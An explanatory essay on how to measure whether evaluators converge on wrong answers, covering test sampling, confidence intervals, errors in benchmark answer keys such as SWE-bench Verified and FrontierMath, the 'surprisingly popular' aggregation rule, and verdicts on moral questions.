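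A test set can be unrepresentative even if nobody meant it to be misleading. Su and colleagues gave 275 workers a 21-question test on whether products were for adults or children, and the average score was 43%. They then drew 300 questions of the same kind at random from their data. Workers who didn't need to pass the test first got 94% of these right. The two groups were different people, but that is unlikely to explain a 51-point gap, so the test questions were probably much harder than usual.

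To estimate how often evaluators reach a stable wrong consensus, the tester should draw questions at random from the real task and establish the answer to each one, however much work that takes. The test can also include hand-picked questions if their results are kept separate. Suppose evaluators reach a stable wrong consensus on 3 of 100 random questions and 15 of 50 hand-picked ones. The rates are 3% and 30%. The combined rate of 12% depends on how many hand-picked questions the tester included, so it doesn't estimate the rate on the real task.

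### Two hundred items at three effort levels

Imagine a company that draws 200 two-choice questions at random from the work its reviewers do and establishes the correct answers independently. It gives evaluators one, five or thirty minutes per question, with 20 new people answering each question at each time limit. A consensus requires at least 16 of the 20 to agree, and a verdict is stable if the same answer reaches consensus at both five and thirty minutes. At thirty minutes per answer, these 200 questions alone take 2,000 hours of work.

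Before anyone opens the key, the (invented) results look like this.

| | One minute | Five minutes | Thirty minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 73% | 81% | 85% |
| Average confidence | 68% | 77% | 83% |
| Items with a consensus | 70 | 153 | 157 |

Extra effort seems to be working. Evaluators agree more and feel surer at every step. Of the 153 questions with a consensus at five minutes, 150 still have the same one at thirty, and three have lost theirs. Another seven questions have a consensus only at thirty minutes, and 40 have none at either time.

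Measured against the answer key, average accuracy was 69% at one minute, 75% at five minutes and still 75% at thirty. The next table groups the questions by their final outcome.

| | Items | Right, one minute | Right, five minutes | Right, thirty minutes | Confidence, thirty minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 138 | 78% | 88% | 91% | 85% |
| Stable and wrong | 12 | 35% | 15% | 5% | 86% |
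| No stable verdict | 50 | 54% | 52% | 46% | 76% |
| All items | 200 | 69% | 75% | 75% | 83% |

Evaluators gave 4,000 answers at each level. At thirty minutes, they gave about 83 more right answers than at five minutes to the questions in the first row, 24 fewer to those in the second, and 60 fewer to those in the third, so the total number of right answers hardly changed. Agreement still rose by about four points, because it rises whenever people move toward the popular answer, even when that answer is wrong. On the 12 questions with a stable wrong verdict, agreement rose from 85% to 95%.

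Confidence doesn't help identify these 12 questions, because evaluators were 86% confident on them and 85% confident on the questions with a stable right verdict.

Twelve wrong verdicts out of 150 is 8%. This is only an estimate, because another random set of questions would have given a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. If p is the observed share, n the number of verdicts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

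[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.08 and n = 150, this gives 0.090 ± 0.044, or about 4.6% to 13.5%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 3.7% to 12.3%. It is less reliable when failures are rare, and if the tester observes none, it gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that failures never happen.

The 8% is the share of stable verdicts that are wrong, the figure that matters to someone who accepts every stable verdict. The share of all questions that end in a stable wrong consensus is 12 out of 200, or 6%, with an interval of about 3.5% to 10.2%. Testers should state which of the two they are reporting.

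The stable verdicts are still far more accurate than individual answers, a quarter of which are wrong even after thirty minutes. But without the answer key, the company might have taken 95% agreement on a wrong answer as its best evidence that the answer was right.

The same data also show why the threshold has to be set before the results are seen. Suppose that a 90% threshold would have produced 78 stable verdicts, three of them wrong. The error rate would then be about 4%, half as high, but 122 questions would have no verdict instead of 50. The stricter threshold may well be a good idea, but if the company chooses it because of these results, it needs new items to confirm the 4%.

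### How many items

A small test can easily miss the problem. Let θ be the share of questions in the real task that end in a stable wrong consensus. A randomly chosen item avoids this outcome with probability 1 − θ, and n independent items all avoid it with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

If θ is 5%, the chance of finding at least one is only 40% with 10 items, 64% with 20, and 95% with 59. The table shows how many items are needed for a 95% chance at other rates.

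| Share of questions ending in a stable wrong consensus (θ) | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. The largest θ that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time solves (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05 and is close to 3/n. If none of 200 items ends in a stable wrong consensus, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 1.5%. After 20 items without a failure, the limit is about 15%, so the tester can't rule out that one question in eight leads to a stable wrong consensus.

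These calculations assume that the items are independent draws from the real task. Fifty versions of the bat-and-ball problem are closer to one item than to fifty, because someone who gets the first wrong will usually get the rest wrong too. Questions from the same document have this problem to a lesser degree. A common correction is to divide the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per document and ρ is the correlation between results within a document. With ten questions from each of 20 documents and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 200 questions provide about as much information as 54 independent ones.

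### Why more evaluators don't replace more items

Suppose the company can afford 4,000 answers at each level. It could have 20 people answer each of 200 questions, or 200 people answer each of 20 questions. If 5% of questions end in a stable wrong consensus, the first test will almost certainly include one, while the second has a 36% chance of including none. With the extra people, the company could measure agreement on the 20 questions very precisely, but it would learn nothing about questions that aren't in the test.

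Adding people also improves the precision of the average less than the number of answers suggests, because the 20 answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If all 4,000 answers at thirty minutes were independent, the 75% accuracy would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. The differences between the three groups of questions alone raise that margin to at least 3.6 points.

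Extra evaluators may not improve the verdicts either. Su and colleagues collected three answers to each of 300 hotel questions in one experiment and five in another. The majority was right on 77.7% of the questions with three answers and 75.0% with five. If the workers' errors had been independent, those figures would have been about 85% and 88%. The small drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the expected gain.

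A test still needs enough people to distinguish consensus from chance agreement. Aroyo and colleagues had 40 people rate each conversation instead of the usual three to five. On about a quarter of the conversations, the votes for "safe" and "unsafe" were nearly equal, a split that a small group could easily miss. If people are evenly divided on a two-choice question, at least 80% of a group of five evaluators will agree 37.5% of the time. With 10 evaluators this happens 11% of the time, and with 20 about 1%.

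Requiring the same answer at two levels filters out most of these accidents. With five new evaluators at each level, an item that divides evaluators evenly gets the same consensus twice about 7% of the time. If 50 of 200 items were like this, the tester would expect three or four accidental stable verdicts, about half of them wrong. With 20 evaluators per item, the expected number is close to zero. With groups that large, any remaining money is usually better spent on more items.

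### Finding the cause of a failure

To find out why the 12 stable verdicts were wrong, the company can give the same questions to new evaluators and change one thing at a time.

| What the new evaluators get | Likely obstacle if many more of them are right |
|---|---|
| Several hours instead of thirty minutes | Too little time |
| A short explanation of the common mistake | A wrong way of looking at the problem |
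| A tool, such as a map, a calculator or the source text | Facts or calculations that people can't supply themselves |
| Nothing new, but the evaluators have a different background or haven't seen the AI's answer | Something the first evaluators had in common |

In earlier experiments, a short explanation helped many people with the bat-and-ball problem when extra time had done little. An explanation would probably help less with the false statement that Lima is west of Miami, because people need a map to correct it. If evaluators have read the same wrong answer from an AI, the company should not blame the question until it has tried evaluators who haven't read that answer.

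The explanation must not give away the answer, or the company will only learn whether people can copy it. The bat-and-ball study avoided this by testing people on a new problem.

The 12 questions are also on the list partly by chance, since a wrong answer counted as a consensus with 16 of 20 votes but not with 15. Some of them will therefore look better the second time even if nothing has changed. For comparison, another new group should answer them under the original thirty-minute conditions.

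Some of the questions with a stable right verdict should go through the same changes. Telling people about a common mistake may just make them distrust their first answer, which helps on misleading questions and hurts on the others. An explanation that raises accuracy from 5% to 50% on the 12 questions with wrong verdicts but lowers it from 91% to 85% on the 138 with right ones would gain about 5 questions' worth of right answers and lose about 8.

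The company should look at each of the 12 questions separately, because they may fail for different reasons. Twenty people are enough to show a change from one right answer to 12 on a single question, but an average over all the questions could hide that a map helped people answer two of them and not the other ten. If specialists with plenty of time and good tools also reject the recorded answer, the company should check the answer key.

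Nobody can write an explanation of this kind for a question that is still unsolved. But if a tool or a different kind of evaluator corrected the errors, the company can use it on every similar question without knowing the answers. The company should then repeat the test with new items, since it chose the remedy for its success on the old ones.

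## Wrong answer keys and questions without a key

When a stable verdict contradicts the answer key, either the evaluators or the key may be wrong. Recent audits of benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing AI systems, found far more errors in expert-written keys than one might expect.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of 350, so the final figure was 42% of the whole set. But the list doesn't separate wrong answers from badly worded questions, so fewer than 42% of the recorded answers may have been wrong.

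SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, and a solution counts as right if it passes a set of automatic tests, so the tests serve as the key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of these tasks, all of which the company's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, one test rejected any program without a function named "get_annotation", although a correct solution could use another name.

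Because OpenAI chose tasks that the model failed, the rate for the other 362 is probably much lower. Even if none of them had a flaw, the rate for the whole set would be about 16%, which is high for a set that experts had already cleaned up, with three independently reviewing each task.

Physicists found even more errors among questions that a model had failed. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They blamed the question or its recorded answer in 86 cases, the scoring in four, and the model in only eight. On some other physics benchmarks, scoring was the main problem. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

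Many of the apparent AI mistakes on physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam may be errors in the exam itself, so it may offer fewer AI mistakes for people to catch than it seemed to. However, the reviewers could see the model's answers, which may have swayed them in doubtful cases.

A key can also be right when most AI models give a different answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, flagged 1,140 cybersecurity questions on which most models' answers differed from the key. An automatic checker with web search examined 998 of them and found the key right on 65.4% and wrong on 23.8%.

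The share of mismatches caused by a wrong key rises with the evaluators' accuracy. Suppose 3% of the recorded answers to a set of two-choice questions are wrong. If evaluators are right on 70% of the questions, about 7% of the mismatches come from errors in the key. That share rises to 37% if they are right on 95% of the questions, and to 75% if they are right on 99%. Good evaluators make few mistakes of their own but still contradict nearly every wrong answer in the key, so a tester should be especially careful about blaming excellent evaluators for a mismatch.

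### Twelve mismatches and an imperfect key

The 3% figure is a reasonable guess for simple questions. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. The rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick drawings. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five people reviewed each one (or each one in a sample, for the largest collections). The rates are minimums because nobody checked the labels that the program didn't flag.

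In the invented test with 200 questions, 12 of the 150 stable verdicts contradicted the key. If 3% of the recorded answers were wrong, the key would be wrong on about four or five of those 150 questions. If the evaluators were right about those questions, they would account for four or five of the 12 mismatches, and the share of stable verdicts that are wrong would fall from 8% to about 5%. By chance, the number of errors in the key for the 150 questions could easily be as low as one or as high as nine.

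But a bad key can also hide mistakes. If the person who wrote the key has the same misconceptions as the evaluators, the evaluators' wrong answers will match the key and count as correct. All 12 mismatches would then be real mistakes, and four or five more would go undetected, for a true error rate of about 11%. So the same test result, with the same number of errors in the key, could mean that anywhere from 5% to 11% of stable verdicts are wrong.

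A tester who rechecks only the 12 mismatches may find that the evaluators were right on some of them, but will miss any of the 138 matches where the key and the evaluators are both wrong. Rechecking can then only make the evaluators look better. To avoid this bias, the tester should also recheck a random sample of the matches. Whoever rechecks the questions should see the possible answers in random order, without knowing which one is in the key or which one the evaluators chose.

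The audits of SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam had this bias because they covered only apparent failures. A wrong answer that matched a wrong key still counted as right.

### Six ways to establish an answer

The best protection against hidden mistakes is a key that doesn't depend on the kind of judgment being tested. The table ranks six sources of answers from most to least independent of evaluators' judgment.

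| Source | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A calculation, or a proof that a computer has checked | It may answer a slightly different question |
| Measurement | Running a measuring wheel along a curved line | The instrument may be faulty |
| Later outcome | Whether a patient recovers within a year | A sensible forecast may fail through bad luck |
| Planted error | A mistake that the tester adds to a report | It may be easier to notice than a natural mistake |
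| Expert opinion | A chemist's answer to a chemistry question | Experts and evaluators may share an assumption |
| Vote | The most common answer among five people | The voters may all make the evaluators' mistake |

The ranking is by independence rather than accuracy. Five people voting on whether a photo shows a cat will probably be more accurate than a poorly calibrated instrument, but their mistakes are more likely to match those of the evaluators.

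A proof is most secure when a computer can check every step, as it can for proofs written in the programming language Lean. But someone still has to translate the question into Lean correctly. For one set of 68 problems, Epoch AI used existing translations for 50 and had an AI system translate the other 18. It warns that some of the translations may contain errors. A derivation that only people have checked is less secure, as FrontierMath shows.

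Outcomes are highly independent because evaluators can give their verdict before anyone knows the answer. But a single outcome can't show that a forecast was unreasonable. If evaluators give a patient an 80% chance of recovery and the patient dies, they may still have judged the case well. Only the results of many such forecasts can show whether 80% was too high.

A tester who plants an error knows for certain that it is an error, even without any expertise. For example, someone who changes a figure in a financial summary from 4.1 million to 1.4 million knows that the new figure is wrong. But the tester doesn't know that the rest of the summary is right, so if evaluators report a different error, the tester has to look into it instead of counting it as a false alarm.

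A vote ranks last because it can't expose an error that the voters and the evaluators share. If the key to Koriat's general-knowledge questions had been the most popular answers among his 41 students, it would have been wrong on all 13 consensually wrong questions. A new group with the same misconceptions would then score about 77% on those questions, when only 23% of its answers were correct.

Repeating the vote that produced an answer key doesn't help much in finding its errors. Social IQa is a set of questions about everyday social situations, with each answer decided by a majority vote of five people. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) had new people vote on 125 of its questions and 125 from a similar set. The new majority agreed with the recorded answer on more than 87% of the questions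 in each set. But when people rated how plausible each answer was without seeing the alternatives, an answer other than the recorded one was rated highest 22.4% of the time.

One of these questions asked how Ash would feel after retaking a failed test and doing better. People rated "proud" the most plausible answer, with an average of 4.8 out of 5, but the key had a different one, and only the change of method revealed the problem.

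Northcutt and colleagues found cases where all five reviewers voted for the same corrected label and it was also wrong. Votes are more useful when the voters have an advantage over the evaluators, such as time to read the whole text, which QuALITY's voters had.

### Checking a key with outsiders

A tester who has written a key can ask outsiders to check it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) did this for the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which they designed to attract false answers. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and a common but mistaken belief is that it causes arthritis. They wrote the questions and answers themselves and gave a source for each, such as a Wikipedia page.

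They then recruited two outside researchers. The first saw 100 randomly chosen questions, each with one true and one false answer, and disagreed with the key about which was true on 7% of them. The second answered 250 random questions from scratch, with internet access and a suggested time of two minutes per question. Lin and colleagues marked 6% of these answers as false.

These percentages measure disagreement with the key, not errors in it. Lin and colleagues suspect that the outsiders also made mistakes, perhaps because they were short of time. The samples are small, so the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from 3% to 14% by the first method and from 4% to 10% by the second. A wrong answer in the key that the outsiders also believed wouldn't show up as a disagreement.

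Lin and colleagues also used the second researcher's answers to measure human performance, which they reported as 94%. They therefore treated the same 6% of answers both as human mistakes and as possible errors in the key. To tell which explanation is right in each case, someone else would have to look up the disputed answers without knowing who gave them.

In a larger set, a tester can use statistics to decide which answers in the key to check first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% had a wrong or debatable answer in the key, compared with 3% of the others. Land also found that some errors had passed unchanged from older question sets into newer ones, so a tester who borrows questions should check their answers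 again.

When able evaluators keep contradicting the key on a question, a statistical method can't determine whether the key is wrong or the question misleads even able people, because the pattern of answers can look the same either way. A tester who automatically deleted such questions would remove the failures the test is meant to find.

Evaluators who repeatedly give the same wrong answers as a key with known errors have probably seen the key. OpenAI similarly became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 programming tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it knew a detail that the tests required but the task description didn't.

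### What a good score shows about other questions

Testers care most about questions without a key, because those are the ones they need evaluators for. If evaluators settle on a wrong answer to 5% of the questions with a key, they will do the same on about 5% of the questions without one only if both kinds of question cause similar errors about equally often.

A tester who draws a random sample from the real task still has to make this assumption if some of the answers can't be established. Suppose the tester draws 100 questions, finds the answers to 70, and sees three stable wrong verdicts among them. Evaluators also reach a stable verdict on 24 of the other 30. The share of the 100 questions that end in a stable wrong consensus could then be anywhere from 3%, if those 24 verdicts are all right, to 27%, if they are all wrong. Assuming that the two kinds of question are alike gives an estimate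 of about 4%, but the data can't confirm that they are.

Evaluators may do worse on questions without a key. A tester's key usually comes from a proof, measurement or record, and evaluators can often use the same things to correct a mistake. Groups solved the puzzle about Paul and Linda because anyone who understood it could prove the answer to the others. If nobody can prove the answer, the tester has no key, and someone who is right has trouble convincing the group.

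AI help could widen the gap. Developers can train models on tasks where a computer checks the result, so the models may become more reliable on those tasks than on advice or policy. If their answers sound equally confident on both, evaluators who have learned to trust a model on questions with a key will trust it too much on the rest.

General ability seems to carry over from one task to another better than particular mistakes do. When Berriche and colleagues compared the scores of ten AI models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, a single common factor accounted for about 95% of the variation. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, but this pattern is easier to find when the models range from small ones to the leading commercial ones. In the bat-and-ball experiments, however, people who had learned to avoid one mistake still made others. Good evaluators are probably good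 on unkeyed questions too, but a few questions that mislead nearly all of them are enough to produce a stable wrong consensus.

Some questions without a key will get one later, and these can be used to test the assumption that the error rate measured on questions with a key carries over to questions without one. Evaluators could judge today whether a drug trial will succeed or a repair will last the winter, and the tester could keep their verdicts until the result is known. If stable verdicts on these questions are wrong about as often as on questions that already had a key, that is some evidence for the assumption, though it is weaker evidence for questions that no future event will settle.

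If evaluators settle on wrong answers even when a proof or a map would correct them, they will probably do the same when there is nothing to look up. A good score is weaker evidence of how they will do on such questions, because the proof or the map may be the reason they did well.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Without a key, a tester may still be able to learn something from how people expect others to answer. McCoy's remedy for the Philadelphia problem, known as the "surprisingly popular" method, is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predict. It comes from Prelec, Seung and McCoy's *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017).

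According to RetailWire, the predicted share of "no" answers in the MIT survey was only 23%. About a third of the students actually answered "no", so the rule selects that answer.

To see why this can work, suppose that a share *a* of people would vote "yes" if "yes" were right, and a smaller share *b* would do so if "no" were right. Everyone knows both shares but not which answer is right. Someone who thinks "yes" is right with probability *q* will expect the share of "yes" votes to be

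qa + (1 − q)b

This figure lies between *b* and *a* for anyone who isn't certain, so the average forecast does too. The actual share is *a* if "yes" is right, which is above the average forecast, and *b* if "no" is right, which is below it. In McCoy's version of the Philadelphia example, *a* is 95%, *b* is 67%, and the average forecast is 81%.

The rule can overturn a majority because it doesn't require *b* to be below one half. It also doesn't need the evaluators' scores on earlier questions. In tests with known answers, it made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, according to MIT News.

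Real people don't know *a* and *b*, and their forecasts of a vote can be quite inaccurate. These errors matter most when few people have the right answer, because even small ones can change the result. Suppose five evaluators out of 100 know the right answer and expect 10% of the group to give it. If the other 95 expect only 3% to give it, the average forecast is 3.35%. The actual share is 5%, which is higher than the forecast, so the rule gives the right answer. But if the 95 expect 6%, the average forecast rises to 6.2%, and the rule fails.

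The rule relies on people foreseeing the popular mistake, which is also easier on some questions than on others. People who solve the bat-and-ball problem have usually been tempted to answer 10 cents themselves, so they can predict that many others will. But someone who correctly judges which of two irregular lines is longer may have no idea that most people disagree. Koriat's students couldn't tell which of these items were misleading even when he warned them, so the rule would probably help much less with such items.

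People can also manipulate the rule. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the original method assumes people answer without strategic motives. An evaluator who wants a particular answer to win can vote for it and predict that hardly anyone else will, which lowers the average forecast and makes the answer look surprisingly popular.

Most of the early evidence for the "surprisingly popular" method came from factual questions such as state capitals. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) noted that researchers had rarely applied the method to future events, and tested it on football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) developed a related method for combining probability forecasts,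 which beat existing methods on 500 two-choice problems of varying difficulty.

Prelec and colleagues suggest also using the rule for legal disputes and for panels that judge scientific or artistic merit, where a tester may have no answers to check it against. The tester then has to assume that people's errors and forecasts follow the same pattern as they do on questions about state capitals. The rule gives less weight to an answer's popularity, but testers still need an answer key to find out whether they can trust it.

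### Questions about values

No proof or measurement settles whether a hospital should give the only available liver to a 25-year-old or to a 60-year-old who has waited longer. Philosophers disagree about whether the question has a right answer apart from what people would conclude after enough thought.

According to ideal-observer theories, the right answer is the one that a judge would approve of if they knew all the relevant facts and were impartial and consistent. John Rawls described a related process, reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and revise both until they fit together. On some readings of Rawls, principles are right because they survive this process. On others, the process is only the best way to look for an answer that is right for some other reason, and convergence is evidence of having found it.

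If ideal reflection determines the right answer, a verdict that survives it can't be a stable wrong consensus. But thirty minutes of discussion is far from ideal, so a real panel can still be wrong about what ideal reflection would conclude. Known-answer items can show whether the panel meets some conditions for an ideal judge, though they can't show which patient should get the liver. For example, a tester can ask how many patients of each age survive the operation and compare the answers with hospital records. If the panel favors the younger patient because it wrongly believes that 60-year-olds rarely survive, its agreement is poor evidence of what an informed judge would say.

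A tester can also look for irrelevant influences without an answer key. Two randomly assigned groups could consider the same arguments in different orders. If one group settles on the younger patient and the other on the older, at least one of them hasn't reached the verdict of ideal reflection, assuming there is only one.

Joe Carlsmith (2021) questions that assumption in *On the limits of idealized values*. He discusses the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. A person can be idealized in many ways, such as by giving them more facts, more time or different experiences, and the resulting versions may disagree. Deciding which version counts already requires a judgment about what matters. He concludes that the view doesn't provide a uniquely authoritative standard unless the versions happen to converge.

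This makes the choice of effort levels more than a practical matter. Suppose a panel settles on the younger patient after a week of private reading but on the older one after a week of discussion. If the question were factual, an answer key could show which method works better. On Carlsmith's account, the question may have no correct answer to put in a key, so someone has to decide how much authority to give each method.

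He does accept that people can make mistakes about how to achieve what they already value, and questions with known answers can test for these mistakes. If a panel wants to save as many years of life as possible but chooses a rule that saves fewer, a calculation based on survival records can show the mistake, but not whether years of life were the right thing to count.

If the right answer does not depend on anyone's reflection, people could reach a stable but wrong consensus about values even after ideal reflection. Tests of facts and calculations can still expose bad reasons for a verdict. But measuring how often convergence leads to the right moral answer requires moral questions with an independent answer key.

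Slavery was once widely accepted, and almost everyone now condemns it. Anyone who is confident that slavery is wrong can use this history as evidence that a moral consensus can be badly mistaken. But if slavery is used as a question with a known answer, the key comes from today's moral judgment, so it can't reveal a mistake that people still make. The history also doesn't show how often moral consensus is wrong, since slavery comes to mind as an example because opinion on it changed.

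A tester can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome, but waiting doesn't settle a question about values. If a hospital panel has to choose between patients, records will eventually show how long the chosen patient lived, but not whether the panel chose the right one. Evidence from factual questions could help here only if people make similar mistakes about values, for instance by trusting the same sources or defending their first answer. That is plausible for some moral mistakes, but others may come from self-interest or a lack of sympathy, which a test on geography or physics wouldn't measure.
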